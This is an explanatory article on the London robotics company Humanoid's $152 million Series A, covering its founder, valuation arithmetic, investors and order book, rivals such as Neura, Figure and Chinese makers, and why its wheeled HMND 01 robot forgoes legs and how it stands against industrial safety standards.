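# Humanoid's $152 million Series A: the funding, the factory robots and the order book

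## The company and the business terms behind the deal

On 21 July 2026 Humanoid, a London company that builds human-like robots for factories and warehouses, announced that it had raised $152 million. The venture capital firm Prime Movers Lab led the round, which valued the company at $1.35 billion, including the new money. Humanoid (2026) said it had raised $270 million in total since its founding, and named the German engineering group Bosch, one of the investors, as the manufacturer of its robots. The company was then two years old and had not shipped a commercial robot, according to The Next Web's *London robotics startup Humanoid raises $152M Series A*.

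### Sokolov and his company

Humanoid is the trading name of SKL Robotics Ltd, according to SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026). Artem Sokolov, who at the time owned a Russian jewellery group, founded the company in London in May 2024. He is also founder and general partner of SKL.vc, a venture builder (a firm that starts companies as well as funding them).

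Sokolov, Humanoid's chief executive, is not listed as an officer in Britain's official company register. Companies House's *Company Overview for SKL ROBOTICS LTD (15702488)* lists a single director, Ruslan Kosarenko, who took the post on 3 May 2024, the day of incorporation. British law does not require a chief executive to be a director, and the list may well have changed since the funding round, because lead investors often ask for a seat on the board. According to CorpSignals' *Skl Robotics Ltd*, a summary of the company's filings, one owner has a stake of more than 75%, and the company issued new shares on 29 May 2026, almost eight weeks before it announced the round. The publisher warns that the summary's numbers are rounded.

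Sokolov's parents, Yelena and Alexei, founded the jewellery group that bears the family's name as a manufacturer in 1993, and he took it over in 2014. By the start of 2025 it also had a chain of about 1,000 shops. In August 2025 he sold it to Anton Pak, a private investor. The Russian daily Kommersant reported the sale, citing unnamed sources, and Pak confirmed it, according to Interfax's *Russian jewelry company Sokolov sold to private investor Pak* (2025). Pak got all of the group's legal entities and trademarks, but Interfax gave no price. Sokolov told Kommersant that the group had been looking for an investor and had considered a stock-market listing, and that he would now concentrate on his own projects and venture investments.

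It is unclear how large the business had grown. Sokolov has written that he took it to a capitalisation of $1 billion, while The Next Web, citing Forbes, put its revenue at $1 billion. A retailer's value and its annual sales can differ widely, so one of the two claims is probably a garbled version of the other.

The sale may not have been the source of Sokolov's first $30 million, although The Next Web mentions the two together. *Inside Humanoid’s plan to put a robot in every home* (Nugent, 2025) reported the $30 million on 25 July 2025, three weeks before the sale became public. By May 2026 the sum had grown to about $100 million, Sokolov told Reuters (2026). The sale may well explain the increase, but that is a guess from the dates.

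Sokolov explained why he moved from jewellery to robots in an August 2024 essay on Humanoid's website, *How My Grandparents’ Jewellery Factory Work Inspired My Mission*. He writes that his grandparents spent their whole working lives in jewellery production, repeating the same tasks millions of times, and that he later watched about 2,000 people do the same jobs every day at his own plant. He concluded that robots could free people from such work, and he expects a universal basic income to follow. He wrote this account while introducing his startup, and nobody else can check the part about his childhood, though the factory part fits what Interfax reports about the group. The essay does not mention labour costs, which he would also have known from employing those workers.

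Humanoid's pitch to customers relies more on a shortage of workers than on the monotony of the work. Alina Kolpakova, the company's chief strategy officer, told Nugent that warehouses were struggling to find younger people to replace those who retire. She said Humanoid would start with factories, warehouses and shops, then move to service businesses from 2029 and probably to households from 2030. "We're building the iPhone of the future," she said. The household robot would be a different model from the industrial ones, because most people don't want a loud, 100-kilogram machine at home.

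Humanoid's first two hires came from Arrival, an electric vehicle startup that has since closed. Dmitrii Rudnitckii, who had led autonomous factory production there, took charge of the robot platform and its applications, and Thomas Shepherd became chief operations officer. Todd Lewis, the head of systems engineering, joined in November 2024 from Agility Robotics, an American maker of two-legged robots. By July 2025 the company had 160 staff in London, Vancouver and Boston and built its hardware in the two North American offices. It has since opened a fourth office in San Diego.

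Sources give different headcounts for Humanoid in July 2026. The company claimed "over 250 engineers, researchers, and innovators", while The Next Web reported roughly 200 engineers. Both can be right, since "innovators" could include almost any employee, and 250 is most likely the whole staff. CorpSignals lists only 18 employees, a number from the last accounts on file. Those accounts presumably cover the company's first months, and they may leave out anyone on a foreign payroll.

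These people work on two versions of a robot platform called HMND 01. One has a human-like torso and two arms on a wheeled base, and the other has two legs for places where wheels are a hindrance. The existing machines are prototypes from the Alpha generation. The next generation, Beta, is due in the last quarter of 2026.

### What the terms mean

Much of what Humanoid has announced depends on finance and robotics terms with fairly exact meanings, and some of the claims sound bigger to readers who do not know those terms.

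A **Series A** is a startup's first large funding round from outside investors. It usually follows a smaller "seed" round, often from specialised funds or wealthy individuals. Humanoid skipped the seed round. Sokolov funded the company himself, and on 13 May 2026 he told Reuters that it still had no external investors. The $152 million round therefore seems to be the first time outside investors have valued the company.

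That price comes in two versions. The **post-money valuation** is the value put on the whole company once the new investment is counted, and the **pre-money valuation** is the same figure without it. For Humanoid the sum is simple:

$1,350 million − $152 million = $1,198 million pre-money.

The post-money label matters because the new investors' share of the company is their investment divided by the post-money valuation. If all the money went into new shares, that share is 152 / 1,350, or about 11.3%. If $1.35 billion were the pre-money valuation, it would be only 10.1%. Either way, the valuation takes the price a few investors agreed on for roughly a tenth of the company and applies it to the rest.

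An order doesn't always oblige the customer to pay. A **pre-order** is a customer's stated intention to take robots, and it may or may not be binding. A **binding order** is a contract that the seller can enforce. In July 2025, Humanoid told Nugent that it was aiming for at least 5,000 non-binding and 1,000 binding orders by the end of that year. At the time, it had one non-binding agreement, for up to 2,000 robots.

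The company claims more than 34,000 pre-orders. In a Forbes interview of September 2026, Sokolov conceded that "these are not committed orders", according to *Humanoid claims 34,000 preorders for wheeled HMND 01*, a summary on the trade website Humanoid.guide. Koetsier, who wrote the Forbes article, leaves this out of a short summary of it, *34,000 Pre-Orders, $2.4 Billion Pipeline*, which presents the pre-orders as the foundation of the business. Humanoid (2026) did announce a binding order on 13 May, a contract with Schaeffler, a German supplier of car and machine parts. It covers between 1,000 and 2,000 wheeled robots by 2032, a small fraction of the pre-orders.

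Such a contract normally follows a **proof of concept**, a short trial that tests whether a robot can do a given job at a customer's site. In one trial, which Siemens (2026) announced on 16 April, the wheeled robot moved totes, the standard plastic boxes that carry parts around a factory, at a plant in Erlangen. A successful trial does not oblige the customer to buy anything. Kolpakova told Nugent that Humanoid's first trial was "super long", and acted out a robot moving in slow motion. The delay came from computing that was too slow for quick decisions.

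Customers can buy Humanoid's robots or pay to use them under a **Robot-as-a-Service** contract, which includes maintenance and support. An online retailer that owns few assets might pay a monthly fee for each robot in its warehouse, while a carmaker might prefer to pay once and own the machine. The company described roughly these two groups of customers to Nugent but declined to give prices. The service is also to include remote operators who can step in when a robot gets stuck, according to Humanoid.guide, and Humanoid wants the robots to pay for themselves in about a year. The drawback for the seller is that somebody has to pay for each robot when it leaves the factory, while the fees arrive monthly.

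Robert Bosch Robotics, a Bosch subsidiary, will build Humanoid's robots as a **contract manufacturer**, a company that makes products designed and sold by another, as Foxconn does with Apple's phones. It will also advise on hardware design and the supply chain. The robots will be built at Bosch's plant at Bühl in the Black Forest, which until now has made electric motors and components for car windows, as Loupia (2026) reported in *Bosch se lance dans les robots humanoïdes*. The Next Web considered this deal more consequential than the money, because a startup normally needs years of sales before it gets access to a manufacturing network of that size. That may be right, but Humanoid still has to find customers for the robots Bosch builds.

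An **actuator** is the motor, gearbox and electronics that move one joint of a robot, such as an elbow. Schaeffler's version combines a gearbox, a motor, a controller and an encoder, which is a sensor that measures how far the joint has turned, according to The Robot Report's *Schaeffler to deploy hundreds of Humanoid robots in its factories* (2026). Such parts are hard to get. Kolpakova told Nugent in 2025 that there was no supply chain for humanoid robots because no company was yet making them in large numbers. She was pleased when a rival announced mass production, since it would give suppliers a reason to invest. Schaeffler has since become Humanoid's preferred supplier of actuators for the wheeled robot, according to Carstens's *Schaeffler and Humanoid enter strategic technology partnership* (2026), published on Schaeffler's own website.

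**Degrees of freedom** are the independent ways a robot's joints can move. A hinge such as a knee has one. A shoulder has three, because the arm can swing forwards, lift sideways and rotate. The wheeled Alpha robot has 29, according to *欧洲诞生一家人形机器人独角兽，A轮融资10亿* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. More degrees of freedom let a robot reach into awkward places, but each one usually needs its own actuator, so the number is a rough guide to what the robot costs to build and how many parts can break.

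### Dates

- **3 May 2024:** SKL Robotics Ltd, the future Humanoid, enters the British company register.
- **13 January 2026:** Humanoid and Schaeffler announce a technology partnership that is to bring hundreds of robots into Schaeffler's plants over five years.
- **March 2026:** Humanoid's robot goes through a trial with Bosch.
- **13 May 2026:** Humanoid and Schaeffler announce their binding contract.
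- **21 May 2026:** Humanoid and Bosch announce their manufacturing agreement.
- **21 July 2026:** Humanoid announces the $152 million Series A.
- **21 August 2026:** German newspapers report Bosch's plan to start production at Bühl in August 2027, among them the Stuttgart daily in Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Ab August 2027* (2026).
- **December 2026:** planned start of the first deployment, at two Schaeffler sites in Germany, which is to run until June 2027 according to Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid Schaeffler deployment brings humanoids to German factories*.

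## Who invested, at what price, and how rivals compare

Four other named investors joined Prime Movers Lab in the $152 million round: Schaeffler, Bosch, Fubon Financial Holding Venture Capital and Aglaé Ventures. Fubon is a Taiwanese financial group. Aglaé invests for Bernard Arnault, who chairs the luxury goods company LVMH and whose other stakes include Uber, Netflix and Revolut, according to GamesBeat's *Humanoid raises $152M Series A, becoming Europe’s first pure-play humanoid robotics unicorn*.

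Humanoid did not announce how much each investor paid. The investors' combined stake of about 11.3% averages a little over 2% each, so control stays with whoever had it before the round.

Humanoid plans to spend the money in four areas. It wants to develop and launch its next-generation robot, and to start mass production of the wheeled version only. It will also place robots with logistics, manufacturing and retail customers for long periods, beginning with the Beta machines. The fourth area is AI and software, including KinetIQ, its own system for running its robots. Humanoid gave no amounts, so it is unclear how much will go into production and how much into research.

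### The lead investor and the Figure connection

Prime Movers Lab usually invests at much lower valuations. It manages more than $1.2 billion, typically invests between $2 million and $30 million and aims for a stake of 15% to 25%, according to F4 Fund, which publishes profiles of investors. At Humanoid's valuation, $30 million would have bought 2.2%, and a 15% stake would have cost $202.5 million, more than the entire round. So the firm must have accepted a smaller stake than usual, and unless it also invested an unusually large amount, most of the money came from the other investors.

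The Next Web introduced Prime Movers Lab as the firm behind the $39 billion valuation of Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots. That seems to be wrong. Figure (2025) named Parkway Venture Capital as the lead investor in the round that set this price, and Prime Movers Lab was not among the ten other investors it listed. GamesBeat credits the firm only with "earlier investments" in Figure, and even that claim has little support. If it is right, Prime Movers Lab gained on paper from the $39 billion valuation, but other investors set it.

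### Where the first $118 million came from

Humanoid's total of $270 million includes the Series A, so the company had raised about $118 million before it:

$270 million − $152 million = $118 million.

Most of the $118 million came from Sokolov, who had put in roughly $100 million by May 2026. That sum must include his first $30 million, since the two together would exceed the total.

That leaves about $18 million unexplained. Sokolov may have kept funding the company. A company with about 250 staff can easily spend several million dollars a month, and Humanoid issued new shares at the end of May, two weeks after he gave Reuters the $100 million figure. He may also have rounded the figure down, or somebody else may have invested shortly before the Series A. The new investors valued the company at about ten times all the money previously invested in it.

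On 17 July, four days before the announcement, *英国机器人公司Humanoid融资1.5亿美元，跻身独角兽* (周, 2026) relayed a slightly different account of the deal from The Information, an American technology news site. An unnamed source had told the site that Humanoid had raised $150 million in a first instalment of its Series A, at a valuation of $1.2 billion, with Schaeffler among the investors. The source also said that the company wanted another $80 million to $100 million by September, and that Bosch and Siemens were in talks about joining.

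周 describes the $1.2 billion as Humanoid's value after the round, but it almost exactly matches the pre-money figure of $1.198 billion. Someone probably confused the pre-money and post-money valuations.

Bosch did join the announced round, but that round was only $2 million larger than the $150 million one in the leak, so either Bosch invested very little or the source had already counted its money. Siemens, which had tested the robot in its own factory, is not among the named investors.

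There is no sign that the extra $80 million to $100 million had arrived by early December 2026. Startups don't have to announce such extensions, so one may have closed quietly, but it would eventually show up in the company register, where British companies must report new shares. At an unchanged share price, another $100 million would put Humanoid's post-money valuation at $1.45 billion and its total funding at $370 million.

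### Is Humanoid Europe's first?

Humanoid calls itself "Europe's first pure-play humanoid robotics unicorn", a claim that would be false without "pure-play". A unicorn is a privately held startup worth at least $1 billion, and a pure-play company has only one line of business.

In June 2026, six weeks before Humanoid's announcement, the German company Neura Robotics announced a round of up to $1.4 billion. Neura was founded in 2019, and its investors include Amazon, Nvidia, Qualcomm, the European Investment Bank and Tether, which issues a digital currency pegged to the dollar. The round valued Neura at $7 billion, according to *Germany’s Neura Robotics Hits $7B Valuation* (Curry, 2026). That is about five times Humanoid's valuation, and the round could bring in five times as much as Humanoid has raised in total.

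Neura also makes robots that are not humanoid. By the end of the decade it wants to build more than a million robots a year, counting both robotic arms and humanoid robots. So Humanoid can defend its claim only by excluding Neura, its biggest European competitor, for having a wider range of products. Humanoid also calls itself the leading "humanoid-first" unicorn in the UK and continental Europe, but it may be the only company in that category.

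The Next Web names a second challenger, THEKER of Barcelona, which raised $85 million in June with backing from LVMH. This is weaker evidence against the claim because The Next Web gives no valuation for THEKER. For the company to be worth at least $1 billion, its investors must have accepted a stake of at most 8.5% for their $85 million.

Schaeffler and Bosch both invested in Neura a month before they invested in Humanoid. Bosch even used the same sentence in the two announcements, about seeing "significant growth opportunities in the field of humanoid robotics", attributing it to its chief executive in June and its chief technology officer in July. Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid wheeled robots draw $152M for factory rollout* calls the investor list "the real industrial signal", because Schaeffler is also a customer and supplier of Humanoid and Bosch is to build its robots. The two do know the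 technology better than a financial investor would. But since they backed competing robot makers, they are betting on the industry as a whole, and their investment is weaker evidence that Humanoid will beat Neura.

### The American and Chinese competition

Figure is the most highly valued of the startups and has raised about $1.9 billion in total, according to Koetsier's *Figure Commits $3.5 Billion To Nvidia-Backed Nscale* (2026). It was valued at $39 billion in September 2025. In October 2026 Nvidia was in talks to invest another $1 billion, according to The News International's *Nvidia eyes major investment in Figure AI robotics* (2026). Blake's *Figure AI Investment from Nvidia Values Firm at $38B* (2026) reported that the talks assumed a pre-money valuation of $38 billion. The investment would therefore value Figure at $39 billion, the same as in September 2025.

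A board member told Forbes that Figure was extending its old round, which would explain an unchanged price. *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫* (周, 2026) summarises the Forbes article; its author is not the 周 who relayed The Information's report. No deal seems to have followed by early December, when Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) still gave $39 billion as the last valuation.

The same summary gives reasons not to judge other companies by Figure's valuation. Figure had reserved $1.2 billion of its 2025 round for two little-known firms, Parkway and Align Ventures. Neither had enough money of its own, so they collected the rest from other investors through pools set up only to invest in Figure. Align accepted contributions as small as $100,000. Much of the case for the valuation rested on fleets of robots that Figure had yet to deploy at BMW and the parcel company UPS. In the 2025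 trial at BMW, one robot worked while another charged, but BMW confirmed that the robots had moved about 90,000 parts.

Apptronik, based in Austin, Texas, is a closer match for Humanoid because it too is still on its Series A. It raised $415 million in February 2025 and about $520 million more a year later, at a valuation of over $5.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Humanoid Firm Apptronik Triples Valuation to Over $5.5 Billion* (2026). The Next Web puts the valuation near $5 billion, which may be the pre-money figure. The two instalments total about $935 million, six times Humanoid's round. Humanoid's claim to the largest Series A for a humanoid-first company is limited to Europe.

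Chinese makers already sell robots by the thousand. AgiBot brought in nearly 2 billion yuan ($300 million) in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), and had built a total of 20,000 robots by September. Unitree took in 1.817 billion yuan (about $270 million) in the first nine months and made a profit of 387 million yuan. Its shares now trade in Shanghai.

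AgiBot delivered about 9,700 robots and Unitree more than 7,000 in the first half of the year, according to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint Research reported in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot*. In the third quarter, AgiBot shipped about 4,900 and Unitree about 4,400, according to estimates by another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, that appear in Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026).

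Delivery figures for the American companies are much smaller. Figure had shipped about 150 robots in total when it raised money at a $39 billion valuation, according to *Robots* (2026), a study by the investment firm Activant Capital. Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred robots or fewer in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, cited in Fortune (2026).

| Company | Latest valuation | Money raised | Robots delivered |
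|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (UK) | $1.35 billion, July 2026 | $270 million in total | No commercial robots by July 2026 |
| Neura (Germany) | About $7 billion, June 2026 | Up to $1.4 billion in the latest round | No count published with the round |
| Figure (US) | $39 billion, September 2025 | About $1.9 billion in total | About 150 by September 2025; a few hundred at most in 2025 |
| Apptronik (US) | Over $5.5 billion, February 2026 | $935 million in the Series A | – |
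| AgiBot (China) | – | – | About 14,600 in January–September 2026 |
| Unitree (China) | Shares trade in Shanghai | – | More than 11,000 in January–September 2026 |

The nine-month totals for AgiBot and Unitree are rough because they combine counts from two research firms. The table has gaps because Western startups publicise their valuations, while the Chinese makers publicise their sales.

Some of the Western figures that look like deliveries are for robots kept in-house or for planned capacity. Brett Adcock, Figure's founder, said in November that the company had "well over a thousand" robots, but these were on its own campus. Neura wants the capacity to build 6,000 humanoid robots in 2026, according to Curry. The size of Neura's order book is also unclear. The company put its order book and "strategic deployment pipeline" together at more than $1 billion, while one of its investors, in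 the same announcement, spoke of a "multi-billion Euro order book".

### How many robots the world is buying

Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Counterpoint figures reported on 4 December in 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Omdia put the total for all of 2025 at little more than 13,000. In August, Counterpoint Research (2026) forecast more than 50,000 for 2026. To reach that, makers need to ship about 12,000 in the fourth quarter, fewer than they shipped in the third.

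Nearly all humanoid robots come from China. The five largest makers in the first half of the year were all Chinese and made 86% of shipments, according to The Standard. Galbot ranked third with more than 1,100 robots, behind AgiBot and Unitree, followed by UBTech with about 1,000 and Leju with 650, as 杨 (2026) reported in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. AgiBot's share then fell from 43% in the first half to 28.8% in the third quarter, while UBTech climbed to third place, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Smart Analytics Global instead ranks UBTech second, with about 4,500 robots that quarter, and puts the Chinese share of the world total at about 97%.

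All of these counts are estimates, and for the first half of 2026 the highest is more than 50% above the lowest. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 robots, Counterpoint 22,000, and the research firm IDC nearly 25,000 (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). A Chinese industry alliance, which has an interest in a high number, claimed over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*). The research firms may also disagree about what to count, for example whether a torso on wheels is a humanoid robot. But they agree on the growth and on China's lead.

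Only part of these totals represents the market for Humanoid's product. More than 60% of the robots shipped in the first half went into entertainment, research, education and the collection of training data, 杨 reported from Counterpoint's figures. About 19% worked as guides and shop assistants. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehouses and logistics for 5%, together about 4,000 robots in six months. Both industrial shares had risen, but in the third quarter most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places.

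Unitree's G1, a small robot that sells for $13,500 and dances at events, doesn't compete with robots that carry boxes through factories. Galbot is a more direct competitor because its S1 is much like Humanoid's wheeled model and is meant for much the same customers. Galbot introduced the S1, a wheeled robot with two arms for heavy industrial loads, in January 2026. In March it announced that the robot had passed acceptance on a production line at the battery maker CATL.

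### Whether the price makes sense

In Humanoid's announcement, Zia Huque, a general partner at Prime Movers Lab, said he expects the industry to consolidate around "a handful of category leaders across the US, Europe, and China", with Humanoid among them. By that reasoning, the investors are paying for the chance that Humanoid becomes one of those leaders, and its current sales hardly matter.

Humanoid looks fairly cheap next to its rivals, at about a fifth of Neura's valuation and a quarter of Apptronik's. If it reached Neura's present valuation, the Series A investors would have about five times their money, less any dilution from later rounds. Humanoid attributes its valuation partly to its speed. It says it built the wheeled prototype in seven months, and it now has a manufacturer and a binding order, which is unusual for a company of its age.

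Neura is a problem for Huque's argument. If only a handful of companies survive across three continents, Europe may have room for just one, and Neura, which is German, has far more money than Humanoid. European factories also may not keep buying from European makers once Chinese robots have a longer record in industry.

More broadly, the rivals' valuations, which make Humanoid look cheap, may themselves be far too high. Activant Capital compares Figure with Japan's Fanuc, the world's largest maker of industrial robots. Fanuc had annual revenue of about $5.5 billion, more than a million installed robots and a stock market value of about $36 billion. Investors valued Figure more highly, though it had only 150 robots. Activant also notes that Figure's valuation exceeded Goldman Sachs's $38 billion forecast for the entire humanoid robot market in 2035. The Next Web writes that several startups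 have already passed the same forecast, but of the companies in the table only Figure has. Comparing valuations with that forecast is also a little unfair, because market forecasts of this kind normally refer to one year's sales, while a company's value depends on its profits over many years.

Fanuc is a better guide to how much revenue Humanoid would need. Its market value was about 6.5 times its annual revenue. At that ratio, Humanoid would need sales of roughly $206 million a year to be worth $1.35 billion, though investors might accept lower sales because they normally pay more for a fast-growing company. AgiBot passed that level in six months and Unitree in nine, so the target is not absurd for a maker of humanoid robots. But Humanoid has yet to report any revenue from robots. It claims non-binding pre-orders for 34,000 robots, almost as many as the whole world shipped between January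 and September.

The $1.35 billion valuation may also overstate what the investors think the company is worth. Venture capital firms usually get preference shares, which pay out before the founder's shares in a sale. Humanoid has not published the terms of its shares. If they are standard, the new investors could recover their $152 million even if the company sold for a small fraction of the valuation, and they would have been willing to pay a higher share price for that protection.

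## The wheeled robot and why it has no legs

The robot that Humanoid plans to mass-produce is about 220 cm tall and weighs 300 kg, as much as four adults. According to the company's specification, *Alpha Wheeled*, the current prototype carries up to 15 kg, moves at up to 2 metres per second (a slow jog) and runs for about four hours on a charge. Humanoid spends roughly 90% of its engineering effort on this robot and far less on the two-legged version, according to Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid AI puts HMND 01 humanoid on wheels for industry*, a summary of a Forbes interview with Humanoid's chief product officer, Sotirios Stasinopoulos.

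### From the base to the gripper

The four-wheeled base carries a torso, a head and two arms, which have 29 degrees of freedom between them. Each arm ends in either a five-fingered hand, which adds 12 degrees of freedom, or a two-jawed gripper, which adds one. A robot has 53 in total with two hands and 31 with two grippers. If each degree of freedom needs its own actuator, the version with grippers needs 22 fewer.

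Colour cameras film the surroundings and depth cameras measure the distance to objects. Force-torque sensors measure how hard the robot pushes, pulls and twists, and touch sensors detect contact. An on-board Nvidia computer runs the KinetIQ software.

Sources differ on the robot's battery life. The specification gives an average of four hours, while Humanoid's home page lists "up to" four. *Humanoid takes seven-month path to HMND 01 Alpha* (Oitzman, 2026) lists eight hours with automatic charging, which presumably includes top-ups during a shift. Stasinopoulos told Forbes that the company is designing for 20 hours of work a day. At four hours per charge, the robot would need five charges in the remaining four hours, so each could take at most 48 minutes. Humanoid has not published how long a charge takes, and customers may need spare robots if it takes longer than that.

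Sources also disagree about the robot's payload and reach. Wessling (2025) reported that it could carry 15 kg with both arms, and more if the load was close to its body. A year later Humanoid.guide put the total at about 10 kg, or 5 kg per arm. The lower number may apply to outstretched arms, but Humanoid has not explained the difference. Wessling also wrote that the robot could pick goods from the floor up to a height of 2 m, and from shelves 60 cm deep, while Stasinopoulos gave Forbes a maximum height of 1.5 m.

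### Why it stands on wheels

A robot on four wheels stays upright as long as its centre of gravity is above the area between the wheels. This takes no power, so if the battery fails or the software crashes, the robot can stop without falling over. A two-legged robot falls over without power because it has to keep its balance over one or two feet. Its sensors constantly measure how far it is leaning, and its computer corrects the joints.

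This makes an emergency stop much harder to design. The red button on most factory machines cuts the power, but cutting the power to a walking robot could drop 90 kg onto the person who pressed the button. Andrea Thomaz, who runs Diligent Robotics, a maker of wheeled hospital robots, says in *Do Humanoid Robots Really Need Legs?* (Kelly, 2026) that a legged robot with a battery problem could fall on somebody.

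Wheels alone don't guarantee stability. Disney has a robot that rolls on a single ball and has to calculate constantly to stay upright, according to Kelly. Humanoid's robot avoids this with its four wheels, and its weight helps too. Suppose it holds a 15 kg box 1.5 m in front of its front wheels. To avoid tipping forwards, its own centre of gravity must be at least this far behind those wheels:

15 kg × 1.5 m / 300 kg = 0.075 m, or 7.5 cm.

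A 90 kg robot would need 25 cm, about the length of a foot. In practice both need more, because stretching out the arms shifts the centre of gravity forwards and sudden movements add to the load.

Wheels also save parts and energy. Legs need extra motors, which can fail, and Kelly reports that legged robots use far more energy because they constantly adjust their balance. She gives no measurements, and Humanoid has not published energy use per task or a price for either version. Battery life is a poor guide to the difference in energy use, because the company's two robots differ so much in weight and may have different batteries.

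| | Wheeled Alpha | Two-legged Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 220 cm | 179 cm |
| Weight | 300 kg | 90 kg |
| Degrees of freedom, without hands | 29 | 29 |
| Payload | 15 kg (10 kg in one report) | 15 kg |
| Top speed | 2 m/s | 1.5 or 2 m/s |
| Time on a charge | About 4 hours | 3 or 4 hours |

Humanoid's *ALPHA BIPEDAL* gives the higher numbers for the two-legged robot's speed and battery life. They are identical to the wheeled robot's, so someone may have copied them. Humanoid (2025) gave a battery life of three hours when it introduced the robot, and Oitzman lists a top speed of 1.5 m/s. The equal number of degrees of freedom is also a little misleading, because the two-legged robot needs some of them for its legs.

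Stasinopoulos told Forbes that legs are not yet robust enough for 20-hour days, and that Humanoid now intends the two-legged version for services and households. That version weighs 90 kg, not much less than the 100 kg machine that Kolpakova said most people don't want at home.

### What wheels cannot do

A wheeled robot can't climb stairs, and large gaps or very uneven floors can stop it too. Its base also needs room, which is a problem in narrow aisles. According to SiliconANGLE, the two-legged version is better for close quarters and places with limited access.

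Some makers of legged robots think these limits are decisive. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, told Kelly that legs are critical to reliability, and asked whether people would rather be on their own two feet or on a Segway. The comparison is a bit unfair to Humanoid, since a Segway balances on two wheels and falls over without power. Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, has more relevant experience because his company used to make a wheeled humanoid. He said its legged robots had improved so much that there was "no reason not to have legs". But 1X is selling its legged robot to households, where stairs are common and robots aren't expected to work 20 hours a day.

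Unlike Hurst, Børnich and Thomaz, Bill Ray, an analyst at the market research firm Gartner, has no robots to sell. He calls legs "a terrible idea" because of the engineering they require. Kelly reports that almost all the robots that moved reliably at the CES technology fair in January 2026 were on wheels.

Humanoid claims that wheels are enough for most industrial work, but its estimates vary. Stasinopoulos told Forbes that wheels could cover "more than 85 or 90%" of use cases. By September the company was claiming roughly 90% of industrial use cases, which Koetsier restated as 90% of industrial jobs. Humanoid's *Wheeled*, an older page on the company's website, says around 80%, and only for logistics. Warehouse floors are flat, so wheels should suit logistics at least as well as industry as a whole. Humanoid may have raised its estimate since that page was written.

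The company has not published a list of the use cases or said how it counted them. One use case might cover ten jobs and another ten thousand, so 90% of use cases could be a very different share of jobs. The claim also seems to be only about where a robot can drive. A job on a flat floor may still involve loads of more than 15 kg, or parts that the robot's hands can't handle.

Still, wheels probably suit most factory and warehouse work, because forklifts and trolleys need flat floors too. Genesis AI, which makes a wheeled robot called Eno, says its industrial customers asked for wheels, according to CyberGuy's *New wheeled robot says no thanks to humanoid hype*. The 90% figure is best treated as a guess by a company that had already chosen wheels.

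### What a 300 kg robot needs before it can work near people

A robot that can't easily fall over can still run into someone, drop a box or hit a person with its arm. At top speed, the wheeled Alpha's energy of motion is

½ × 300 kg × (2 m/s)² = 600 joules,

about eight times that of a person walking.

Humanoid needs a CE mark to sell the robot in the European Union. The mark is a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU law. For machines, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to replace an older directive in January 2027. Manufacturers don't have to follow technical standards, but they must justify any departure from them, according to the online guide *Introduction to robot safety standards*. Following a recognised standard therefore saves a company from having to make its own case that a machine is safe.

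ISO 10218 is the main standard for industrial robots. ISO, the international standards organisation, published the current edition in February 2025, and Europe has since adopted it, according to IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots*. Part 1 covers the robot itself, which ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) treats as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers its use in a particular installation. So a certificate for HMND 01 would not show that it is safe at a given workstation, where it might handle sharp metal parts next to a busy walkway.

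ISO 10218 was written for robot arms, so a robot that drives around needs further rules. Stasinopoulos said the wheeled version could draw on standards for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, and for autonomous mobile robots. He may have been thinking of ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks. It applies to load-carrying vehicles with at least three wheels that "remain stable in the absence of power", according to BSI's *Driverless industrial trucks and their systems*. The wheeled robot seems to fit that description, though the standard was not written with humanoids in mind. ISO is preparing a more general standard, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, which was still a working draft in June 2026.

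Legged robots have no such standards to rely on. In 2025 Aaron Prather of the standards organisation ASTM pointed out in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that no existing standard fully dealt with the risks of robots that balance actively. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill that gap. It will cover any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay balanced, including those that balance on wheels. In June 2026 it was a committee draft under consultation, and there is no sign that it had moved further by early December. It still needs a wider vote and final approval.

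Stasinopoulos expects standards for two-legged robots in late 2027 or early 2028, which may be optimistic. According to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, work on ISO 25785-1 began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would end in mid-2028. The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict their access, so it won't cover shops or homes.

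Humanoid wants a fully certified wheeled product by late 2027. But the first deployment at Schaeffler is due to start in December 2026, and Bosch plans to begin production in August 2027. On this schedule, robots will be working in factories before the company expects full certification. That need not be illegal or dangerous. Schaeffler can fence them off from people, for example, and "fully certified" may mean certified to work without fences. But fencing makes the robots less useful, because much of the appeal of a human-like machine is that it can take over a person's workstation without anyone rebuilding the factory.

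Even a complete set of standards would leave some doubts. Koetsier (2026) points out in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that a polished demonstration does not show how a robot handles rare and messy situations. The article cites Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that supplies data for training AI, who argues that robots need to learn from every failure and that their makers should be able to show how they do. Cass has an interest in companies collecting more data, and his worst cases are homes with children and pets. Factories are easier, but people there also walk where they shouldn't.

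### Seven months from concept to prototype

Humanoid says it built the wheeled Alpha in seven months and the two-legged one in five, compared with an industry average that it puts at 18 to 24. Stasinopoulos's biography on the company's website, in *Meet the team engineering the future*, gives eight months for the wheeled robot, perhaps because the count starts from a different date.

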